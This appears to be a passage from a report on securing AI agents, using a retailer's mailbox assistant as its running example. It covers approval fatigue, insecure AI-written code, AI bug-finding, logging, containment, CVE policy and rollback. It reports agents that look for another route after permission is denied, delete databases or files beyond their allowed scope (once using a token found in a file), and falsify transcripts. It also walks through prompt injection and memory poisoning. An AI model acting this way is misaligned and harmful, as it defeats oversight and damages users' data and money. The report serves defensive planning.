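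Employees must also be able to refuse without being blamed for the delay. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If the retailer judges its support team by how quickly customers get answers, every refusal counts against the employee who makes it. Many agents also try another route when someone denies them permission, so the retailer's software should block the refund itself, whichever tool the assistant tries next.

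Organisations can reduce the number of approval requests without giving up review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the person all the changes together, and adding a second reviewer for consequential actions. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but they would probably read the same summary and make some of the same mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who intervene earlier, anticipating failures and revising an agent's plan before it starts, when corrections are easy.

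Batch review is safest when the retailer can still reverse the actions. For example, it could hold small refunds until the next morning so that an employee can review them together and notice that nine are going to the same address, which the employee could not see from a single approval request. Prior approval is most valuable for irreversible actions, such as sending a risky email, but a reviewer's mistakes also do the most harm there. If reviewers cannot catch enough of the assistant's errors, the assistant should not have the power to take those actions.

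The retailer can test how well its reviewers catch fraudulent requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene and whether the system recovers, rather than by whether there is an approval button. The retailer could plant one harmless imitation of a fraudulent request each working day and count the refusals. If reviewers refused 16 in 20 tests, that would suggest an 80% catch rate, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The tests might also improve attention, since employees would see a suspicious request every day instead of once a week.

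## Does AI in software development and defence remove more weaknesses than it adds?

Companies that write software with AI have the same reviewing problem as the retailer, except that somebody has to approve whole programs instead of single refunds. AI may add flaws that nobody notices. But companies can use it to find flaws that people left in older software, and attackers can use it to exploit the flaws that remain.

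Evidence on the flaws AI adds comes mostly from tests of coding agents, while evidence on the flaws it removes comes from software maintainers' records. The two counts have no common unit, so they can't be used to calculate a net effect.

### How coding agents introduce flaws

Models learn to write code from public examples, many of them insecure. A developer who asks for a page that searches orders may get one that inserts the customer's search text directly into an SQL command, because a lot of old code does that.

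Insecure code in the developer's own project has a similar effect. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In these languages, small mistakes in handling memory can let an attacker take over a program. The two tasks in each pair were identical, except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. When that code was insecure, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average.

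The effect was much smaller when agents wrote 96 web applications from scratch. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no neighbours. Agents probably copy surrounding code more when they are filling a gap in existing code.

When the researchers prompted the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so they could evidently detect many of the flaws they had written. When the agents were prompted instead to explain their choices, their explanations cited following other code in the project in 76.5% of cases, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Instructions to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it.

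Agents also lack context that nobody has written down. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

In one task, an agent running the Kimi K3 model had to write a tool that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It chose a standard reading function that lets a file create any object it names. Pickle files, which some developers use for models, carry a similar risk. The tool passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. None of the 33 checks the agent had written caught the problem.

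The best of the six agents, Claude Fable 5, produced code that worked and resisted the attack in 25.1% of tasks. The agents did best on memory errors, with a pooled success rate of 34.3%, because a careful programmer can prevent those with checks in the code they are working on. They succeeded less than 1% of the time when the flaw disclosed information that the program should have withheld. The instructions didn't say which information was private, just as the retailer might forget to tell its agent that a courier may see a customer's address but not their past orders.

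The researchers repeated the test on four agents with one extra sentence that asked for secure code.

| Agent's model | Code works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder takes no effort to include and helped three of the four a great deal, so there is little reason to leave it out. Even with it, more than half of the results were still broken or insecure.

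The researchers based every task on code that already contained a vulnerability, and they favoured difficult cases, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable. The original code, presumably written mostly by human programmers, would have scored zero. The benchmark therefore shows that agents repeat many known mistakes, but not whether they make more of them than people do.

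Studies of more ordinary code find lower rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a survey by Schreiber and Tippe, who found at least one known type of weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files whose developers had credited an AI tool. Many files do nothing that matters for security, so the rate for code that handles logins or payments could be much higher. The same paper cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed and newer, larger models did no better. Sun and colleagues cite other work in which newer models improved. The studies used different tasks and models, and the disagreement is unresolved.

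### What has changed since the first experiments

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable in situations where security mattered. Two experiments published in 2022 and 2023 compared programmers with and without an AI assistant. Perry and colleagues found that people with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found at most a small increase in serious flaws among students writing in C with an assistant. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes the conclusions as partly conflicting.

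In those experiments, a person wrote the program and decided whether to accept each suggestion. Agents now explore a project, write several files and run the tests themselves. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents daily. They also cite Google's figure that agents generate 75% of its new code, and say that developers review a shrinking share of the changes. The early experiments tested whether an assistant makes programmers careless, which matters less if nobody reads the code.

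### Invented package names

Most programs depend on packages, ready-made code that developers download by name from a public registry. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Attackers can find these invented names by asking popular models ordinary programming questions and noting which ones recur, then register them for their own code. When a developer installs one of these packages on an agent's recommendation, the attacker's code runs with the developer's access.

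The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly, which they often do. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names came back in all ten repetitions.

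Those models are now old, and their successors probably invent fewer names. An agent that runs its own code will also notice when an installation fails, but it won't fail if an attacker has already registered the invented name. A more dependable defence is an approved list of packages, with a person checking each new name before it is added. Companies can also refuse packages added to the registry in the last few days.

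### More code than reviewers can read

Faster output can increase the number of flaws even if AI writes code as securely as people do. Suppose the retailer's developers write 10,000 lines a month with one flaw in every 1,000 lines, and reviewers catch 60% of the flaws in the code they read, so four of the ten flaws reach customers. The developers then adopt a coding agent and produce 30,000 lines a month, but the reviewers can still read only 10,000. They catch six of the 30 flaws, and the other 24 reach customers.

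If the agent halved the flaw rate, 12 flaws would still get through, three times as many as before. To return to the earlier number, the retailer would have to cut the flaw rate by more than 80% or find another way to review the remaining 20,000 lines. Reviewers who try to read everything are likely to tire like people who approve an agent's commands all day.

Change control, the process of approving and recording changes to an organisation's live systems, also becomes harder. It lets staff trace a fault to a particular change and undo it. If the retailer releases forty changes a day instead of four, staff will have many more changes to check when refunds stop working.

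AI can do some of the reviewing. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six agents produced a secure solution for 44.0% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone, so a second model might catch flaws that the first one missed. Having agents review their own work also looks promising, since they identified about 70% of their flaws when Sun and colleagues asked them to. But Sun and colleagues tested this only on code they already knew was flawed, so they didn't measure how often agents would raise false alarms about sound code. Too many false alarms would use up the time the review was supposed to save.

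### What AI has found in existing software

The best evidence that AI removes weaknesses comes from Firefox, because its developers both confirmed the flaws and fixed them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found 271 of the flaws, all of which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high-severity, meaning that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Including the other flaws Mozilla found with AI, AI found roughly four-fifths of those fixed that month.

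One of the bugs was 15 years old and another was 20, so they had survived years of expert attention. Mozilla says its earlier experiments with AI had produced too many false reports to be useful. Newer systems write and run a test for each suspected flaw and discard any flaw they cannot reproduce. Mozilla had previously changed Firefox's design to block one family of attacks, and its logs showed that the models tried such attacks many times and never succeeded.

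Anthropic has also searched hundreds of open-source projects for flaws. One it found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. The project has since fixed the flaw.

Most of the flaws Anthropic reported have no fix yet. The table combines its May figures, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, with its November figures (Anthropic, 2026).

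| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports without a fix tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over those five months, Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day, while the number of fixes grew by about three a day. The real gap between these rates was somewhat larger, because Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in November (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

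Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, meaning only that they had replied. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and judged 94.2% to be real, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside review.

A real bug is also not always a vulnerability. In November, an Anthropic service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a data transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about.

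Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, close to the rate the outside firms found, but only 11% identified a vulnerability by the maintainers' standards. The total of 4,458 unfixed flaws may therefore overstate the danger, but the maintainers still have to read each report to find out which flaws are less dangerous.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

Anyone with money for computing can run a hundred searches for weaknesses at once, but repairs depend on people who know the project. Many open-source projects have only a few such people, often volunteers. They have to reproduce the problem, check whether somebody has already reported it, judge how serious it is, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. AI often suggests a fix, but Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says most of the suggestions for curl needed further human work. More than 100 people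 contributed code to Mozilla's effort, a number few projects could match.

Until early 2026, the main complaint was about false reports, which led curl to stop paying rewards for reported flaws on 1 February. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the false reports had largely gone, the volume of reports had doubled, and 15% to 16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Accurate reports are harder on maintainers in one respect, because maintainers cannot responsibly ignore them. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg describes working longer hours than ever while the reports keep coming.

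The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, has had the same trouble. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), says the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. Several people now find the same bug with similar tools, and because the list is private, they can't see that someone else has already reported it. Tom's Hardware reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May.

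To cope, maintainers have changed how they work. The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that this may have been the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, the team has handled all but the most serious reports in public so that more people can help. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws before a fix is released.

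A fix in the original project also doesn't reach everyone who uses the code. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power company whose scanner had flagged an old copy of curl's library on its Windows computers as vulnerable. Curl had already fixed the flaws, and the company asked the curl team to update the copy. The team couldn't, because another application had installed it and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

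### AI in security operations

Defenders also use AI to sort alerts. Suppose a company's monitoring produces 5,000 alerts a day, five of which are real attacks, and staff have time to examine 100. If they chose at random, they would find a real attack about once every ten days. If a model placed four of the five among the top 100, they would find four a day and miss one. The risk is low if the model only ranks the alerts, because staff would not have read most of the lower-ranked ones anyway. A tool of this kind helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

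The benefit is hard to measure across companies. IBM associates extensive use of these tools with a saving of $1.93 million per breach, but that figure also covers automation without AI and leaves out any breaches the tools prevented. Companies may also be using agents for the wrong job. In IBM's data, half of the breached organisations used agents to hunt for threats, but fewer than one in five of those used them to find and manage vulnerabilities, the task that Cybersecurity Dive (2026) says suits them best.

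An agent that responds to attacks is riskier than one that ranks alerts. To be useful, it may need permission to disconnect computers, suspend accounts and read everyone's logs, which makes it one of the most privileged AI components in the company. It also has to read text that attackers wrote, because alerts contain file names, email subjects and web requests. An attacker could give a file a name that reads like an administrator's note approving the file, and the agent might close the alert. Or the attacker could imitate an intrusion from the support team's accounts and get the agent to suspend them all, which would shut down the mailbox.

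The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed this problem in July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. It expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but repeats the joint guidance's advice on low-risk tasks and human approval. It advises organisations to add autonomy only as confidence grows, and to make sure staff can interrupt the agent and reverse its actions. Following this advice slows the response. A company could let the agent disconnect a single laptop for an hour without approval, since a mistake would do little harm, but require approval before it acts on a payment server.

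Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If a defender's AI agent crashes a server, it causes the kind of outage the company was paying to avoid, whereas an attacker whose agent does so loses only one target.

### Who gains

Attackers were exploiting software flaws more often even before the strongest AI models arrived. In Verizon's 2026 data, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, more than began with stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon says AI has helped cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. The data predate the 2026 surge in vulnerability discoveries, so the 31% does not reflect it.

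Evidence from later in 2026 points to more attacks, though not new kinds. In early November, British officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Both reports can be true because attackers can use AI to exploit old flaws faster without using the newly discovered ones.

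When a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to learn how to attack systems that still run the old one. The danger to a company depends on how long attackers can exploit the flaw before the company installs the fix.

| Time attackers need after the fix appears | Exposure if the company installs it in 1 day | In 14 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
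| 60 days | None | None | 30 days |
| 7 days | None | 7 days | 83 days |
| 6 hours | 18 hours | Almost 14 days | Almost 90 days |

The company that takes 14 days to install fixes is affected most. It was safe when attackers needed two months, but now it is exposed for almost the whole fortnight after every serious fix. There are also many more fixes to install. Epoch AI found that 21 major software organisations together published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026 as in any month before Mythos Preview. Some of that increase may come from greater interest in looking for bugs.

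AI probably removes more weaknesses than it adds in widely used software that has a well-staffed maintenance team and updates automatically. Firefox is the clearest case. Mozilla plans to have AI models check each code change before release, which should catch some new flaws as well as old ones. A net increase in weaknesses is more likely in software that a company's AI agents write for its own use, because nobody outside the company examines it and perhaps nobody inside does either.

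Organisations that patch slowly may end up worse off even if the total number of flaws falls. Some, such as a hospital whose scanner only works with an old operating system, have no quick way to fix this. The NCSC warned in a 2025 press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, that AI would separate organisations that keep up with attackers from those that fall behind. It has since cautioned that some old technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it, according to The Record.

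By 1 December 2026, the centre was advising organisations to install fixes within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many companies can't install fixes that quickly because they need days to test whether an update breaks anything. Exposing fewer systems is easier for the retailer. If its order database accepts connections only from the mailbox assistant and a few staff computers, a stranger on the internet can't reach it directly, and the retailer has more time to test the fix.

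## Can organisations detect, contain and undo a compromise of an AI component?

A retailer that installs every fix within hours can still lose money to a persuasive email, so it also needs a plan for attacks that succeed. The damage depends on how soon staff notice the attack, how quickly they can stop the AI assistant, and how much of its work they can reverse.

### Why a manipulated assistant looks like a working one

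An intruder on a server usually leaves signs, such as a login from an unfamiliar address or a program that nobody installed. A customer who manipulates the mailbox assistant leaves neither of these, because the assistant uses its own key and its usual tools. The model file is also unchanged, so its hash still matches the developer's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that security teams typically tune detection software to normal behaviour, so it may miss an impostor using a trusted agent's identity until there is a confirmed anomaly.

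Running a suspicious request again may not show whether it was an attack. Suppose the assistant refunded a lamp without asking for a photograph, and staff feed it the same email 20 times. If it asks for a photograph in 17 runs and pays without one in the other three, staff know that the email can trigger the error, but not whether the sender designed it to.

Managers had similar trouble with earlier learning systems. Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, in *Trusting the Needle in the Haystack*, interviewed 20 people at 15 organisations, mostly managers, developers and security experts. One theme was how hard it is to tell a valid but surprising output from a sign of tampering. Companies use these systems partly to find patterns that people would miss, so a surprising output is weak evidence of tampering. Tampering is easier to spot in refunds, which the retailer can check against a written policy,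 than in demand forecasts, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

An agent's logs are long and loosely structured, which makes them less useful for investigating a compromise. Each call to the model can repeat the standing instructions, the conversation so far and every retrieved document. The six agencies point out that tools can also run outside the monitored system. A log may therefore record that the assistant called a tool but not what the tool did.

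### Which records to keep

David C advises designers to work out what normal operation looks like and what an attacker might want, then log enough to spot suspicious activity. That may include the model's full input and output. The six agencies also advise logging changes in identity and privileges, and what information the agent retrieved.

| Record | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
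| Full inputs and outputs | The text that manipulated the model | A second copy of customers' correspondence |
| Retrieved documents and memory entries | Which answers a false entry could have affected | Little, if the log stores a reference and not the whole text |
| Tool calls and their results | What the assistant actually did | Some personal data, such as order details |
| Changes in identity and privileges | When the assistant gained access, and who granted it | Very little |
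| Failed and refused calls | An attacker who is still experimenting | False alarms from honest mistakes |

Failed tool calls are probably the most useful thing to monitor for the effort involved. If the assistant normally makes three failed order lookups a day and one sender's emails cause 40 in an afternoon, staff have a reason to investigate before any money leaves the organisation.

Keeping a full record of a system like the mailbox takes little storage. If it handles 1,000 emails a day, with three model calls per email and 40 kilobytes of text per call, the record would grow by 120 megabytes a day. That is about 44 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a phone. An agent that works for hours on large files produces far more data.

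Privacy is the harder problem. A complete log contains every customer's complaints and addresses, so a thief who can't reach the order database may steal the log instead. Deleting the full text after 90 days reduces that risk, but the average breach in IBM's 2026 study took far longer than that to identify and contain. By then, the retailer would have deleted the email that started the attack. It could keep the tool calls and references for longer than the full text, and encrypt the text so that only investigators can open it. It would still have to choose a deletion date, after which some attacks would be impossible to reconstruct.

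The assistant should not be able to change its own log, and the six agencies want a person to review any request to delete a log. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case suggest that tampering is a realistic risk. The agencies also advise monitoring an agent's internal reasoning, although models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable record of how they reach their outputs.

Independent records make up for some of this. If the assistant reports that a customer attached a photograph, ordinary software can check the mail server's record of attachments. A mismatch gives staff a specific case to examine, though it doesn't prove an attack, and finding it doesn't require interpreting the model's reasoning.

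### Stopping an agent

Staff may have very little time to respond to an alert. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September incident in which Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions allowed it to modify only a test copy. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the retailer's payment system could suspend the refund tool after 30 refunds in an hour while employees investigate.

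The joint guidance tells organisations to develop and test procedures for containing a compromised agent, but it does not give the steps. A sensible order for the mailbox would be:

1. Block the tools. Administrators set the payment system and the mail server to refuse the assistant's requests. This stops most of the harm while the assistant keeps running, so its working data survives.
2. Revoke the credentials, including any tokens that the assistant holds for other services. A service that stores earlier permission decisions has to discard them, or it may keep honouring them.
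3. Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs. A sub-agent with its own token can carry on after its parent has stopped. If the retailer has recorded each delegation, as the six agencies advise, staff have a list to work through.
4. Isolate shared tools and memory. Other agents may read the same notes, so staff should block access until they have checked them.
5. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the prompt, the memory, the tool settings, the model's version number and the logs before anyone resets anything.

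People under pressure often restart a misbehaving system to try to get it working again, but restarting an agent can erase the only copy of the text that manipulated it.

At 1,000 emails a day, suspending the mailbox for an hour delays only about 42 messages, so the retailer can tolerate many false alarms. A company whose agents run a warehouse would lose much more in an hour, so it needs a separate off switch for each tool.

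### Whether flaws in models get CVE numbers

The attack may have used a flaw that other companies share. Flaws in ordinary software are usually identified by a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that both patching rules and scanners depend on these numbers. When US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, that usually means those in the national database, where every entry needs a CVE number. Commercial scanners match the software version on a computer against the list. Routine maintenance can therefore easily miss a flaw that has no number.

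Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. The existing system handled ordinary bugs in machine-learning libraries, such as a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, but in recent years it had rarely been used for flaws in a method that many products share. The last comparable case was probably in 2008, when researchers demonstrated practical attacks on the hashing algorithm MD5. CVE rules assigned a single number to a flaw in a shared protocol only if nobody could use the protocol securely. Under that rule, one number for prompt injection might cover every LLM, and a scanner would flag all of them without identifying a safe version.

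NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a similar objection. The chip company, which also publishes models and software for running them, argues that CVE numbers are for discrete flaws that somebody can fix. It regards memorised training data and susceptibility to crafted inputs as general properties of machine learning that the surrounding application has to control. It allows one possible exception, a deliberately poisoned model, because users can look for the specific backdoored file and replace it.

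The argument works well for weaknesses that all models share equally, but models differ. In tests by Ye and colleagues, one model obeyed conventional injections far more often than most, so a company running it could benefit from a notice to switch models. NVIDIA also publishes models, which gives it an interest in keeping vulnerability records from being filed against them, although its rule would file more records against frameworks, which it publishes too. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) takes the more practical view that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or an LLM.

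The CVE programme has moved towards NVIDIA's position without ruling out flaws that involve a model. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, covering prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. The group that wrote it emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. For example, an entry for the software development platform GitLab, republished by Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL, classes the flaw as a failure to neutralise text that goes into an LLM's prompt. The entry lists the affected versions of GitLab, so an administrator knows which update to install.

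| Flaw | Likely to get a CVE number? | What the retailer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A library runs hidden commands when it loads a model file | Yes | Install the fixed version |
| An application lets injected text reach a powerful tool | Yes, if the flaw is in a product that others use | Install the fixed version |
| A published model file contains a deliberate backdoor | Possibly | Replace the file |
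| A model sometimes obeys text in emails | Probably not | Limit what the model can do |

In 2026, the programme focused more on flaws found by AI than on flaws in AI. More than 700 people registered for its July forum on the subject (CVE Program, 2026), where speakers stressed that a CVE number identifies a flaw but not its urgency. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign numbers to flaws they discover in other people's software, but it does not create numbers for weaknesses in the companies' own models. A clean report from the retailer's scanner therefore gives some information about its servers but very little about whether a customer can mislead its assistant.

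### Reporting a flaw, and what suppliers must do

Someone who discovers a flaw may struggle to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports.

Where reporting channels exist, they differ widely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. To identify the AI involved, most asked for little more than the model's name, although a developer also needs to know the version and whether the person used a website, an API or somebody else's product. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so a researcher whose attack works on five companies' models has to notify all five.

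Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers and public databases, which should save time for people reporting flaws. But the form doesn't oblige recipients to act, and a developer may have no quick fix. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on an expert workshop, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) predicted that developers would more often keep AI systems with known flaws online and focus on limiting the harm.

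Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available if it concerns an exploited vulnerability, or within a month if it concerns a severe incident. The act's technical requirements for products follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

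The 14-day limit depends on a fix eventually existing. If a model's tendency to obey injected text has no complete fix, the supplier has to decide whether a new filter or further training counts as a corrective measure. If neither does, the final report may never fall due. The early warning is still useful because it alerts the authorities that attackers are using the weakness, even if nobody can remove it.

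### Restoring service and restoring trust

A restart can get the mailbox answering email again in a minute but leave a false entry in the assistant's memory. The retailer can trust the mailbox again only when there is good reason to think that the attacker's changes are gone.

| What staff roll back | How they do it | What they lose | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business data | Restore a backup or reverse individual entries | Legitimate changes since the backup | Money already spent and emails already sent |
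| Stored memory | Delete the false entries or restore an earlier copy | Useful notes saved since then | Notes the assistant wrote because of the false one |
| The model | Load an earlier version | Later improvements, including better resistance to attack | Poison that was already in the earlier version |

Data is usually the easiest of these to restore, provided that a good copy exists.

### Backups that an agent cannot delete

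In April 2026, an AI agent trying to fix an unrelated problem deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses depend on. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found a Railway access token in a file on the user's computer and used it to request deletion of the storage volume holding the data. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project.

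Railway's website would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours and let the customer cancel it, but the agent sent its request through the API, which deleted the volume at once. The deletion also made the volume's backups appear unavailable, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. But Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes the founder's 27 April confirmation of the recovery.

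Railway wrote this account and has a reputation to protect, but it is open about the flaws in its design. An old API route lacked the 48-hour delay that the website had, and the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Railway has since added the delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

PocketOS was lucky that Railway's disaster backups could help. Another Railway customer lost a volume that same month and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. It is unclear whether the disaster backups could have helped in that case too. They may not help if someone deletes records inside a database and leaves the volume in place. A reply in another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, calls that a very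 different scenario.

A backup is therefore safe from an agent only if the agent cannot reach any credential that can delete it, including credentials nobody meant to give it, such as a token in a forgotten file. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Cross reports that the files survived only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show from a production server, and that the backup system had failed. The makers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor", which fairly describes a failure to test the backup.

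A 48-hour delay also helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a database at 6 pm on a Friday, the delay ends at 6 pm on Sunday, before most offices reopen on Monday.

### Removing what a model has learned

Rolling back a model requires an earlier version that the attacker never affected. If no such version exists, the developer has to remove the influence of the poisoned data from the current model. The dependable method is to train it again without that data, which is expensive and works only if the developer can identify all the poisoned documents.

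Researchers have looked for methods, known as machine unlearning, that remove data with less computation than retraining the whole model. One is to split the training data into parts, say 20, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. This works well when a customer wants one complaint removed. It helps much less when an attacker has scattered 250 poisoned documents at random, because all 20 parts would almost certainly contain some and every model would need retraining.

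Other methods adjust the finished model directly. In 2024, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of them on image classifiers and language models and found that they failed to remove the effects of poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computation. Experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that further training on clean text is slow. Newer methods may do better, but a developer would still have to show that the backdoor has gone, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

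Most retailers can avoid this problem by not training the assistant on customers' emails and by storing the information it needs later in separate notes that staff can read and delete.

### A false instruction found after 30 days

On day 0, a fraudster writes to the automated mailbox about a broken lamp. The email includes a fake policy notice: damage claims no longer need a photograph, and the assistant should copy each claim to an outside claims office. The assistant saves this as a note and retrieves it whenever a customer reports damage.

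The mailbox receives 1,000 emails a day, 20 of them damage claims with an average refund of €40. The refunds total €800 a day, below the daily cap of €2,000, and none exceeds the €50 limit for a single refund, so neither limit stops any of them. On day 30, an employee preparing a claim against the courier notices that many refunds have no photograph.

Staff block the refund and email tools, revoke the assistant's key and copy its memory. They then have to find out what the note affected. If the log shows which notes went into each prompt, a search returns 600 conversations, which take 50 hours to review at five minutes each. Otherwise, staff may have to review all 30,000 emails, which would take 2,500 hours.

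They must also search the memory for notes that the assistant wrote in those 600 conversations. Suppose it saved 3,000 notes during the month, 200 of them in the affected conversations. One of those 200 might state that a particular customer never needs to send photographs, and the assistant would keep following it after staff deleted the original. Staff therefore have to repeat the search, starting from the 200 notes and then from any notes written under their influence, until they find nothing new.

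Of the 600 refunds, 450 had a photograph anyway. Staff ask the other 150 customers for one and confirm 90 of the claims. The remaining 60 cost the retailer €2,400, some of which it may recover. It can't recover the 600 messages that the assistant sent to the fake claims office, which contained customers' names, addresses and purchases.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the retailer normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach of personal data to notify the regulator, and it must tell the customers if the risk to them is high. Warning all 600 seems wise in any case, because a fraudster who knows what they bought can convincingly pose as the retailer. The retailer also needs to tell the assistant's supplier, since the same email may work on the supplier's other clients. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers the supplier's product and the attack exploited a vulnerability in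 that product, the supplier then has 24 hours to send its early warning.

Rebuilding the memory from a backup is difficult. If the retailer keeps nightly copies for 14 days, the oldest is from day 16 and contains the false note. A copy from before day 0 would be clean but would lack the month's 3,000 notes. The retailer should probably delete the false note and the 200 doubtful ones and keep the rest, but it can do this only if it recorded which conversation each note came from.

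The model may also need to be restored. Suppose the retailer adjusted it on day 20 using recent conversations. By then about 400 of them contained the false policy, so the model may have learned to skip the photograph even with no note present. Staff should restore the version from day 19 and repeat the adjustment later with checked conversations.

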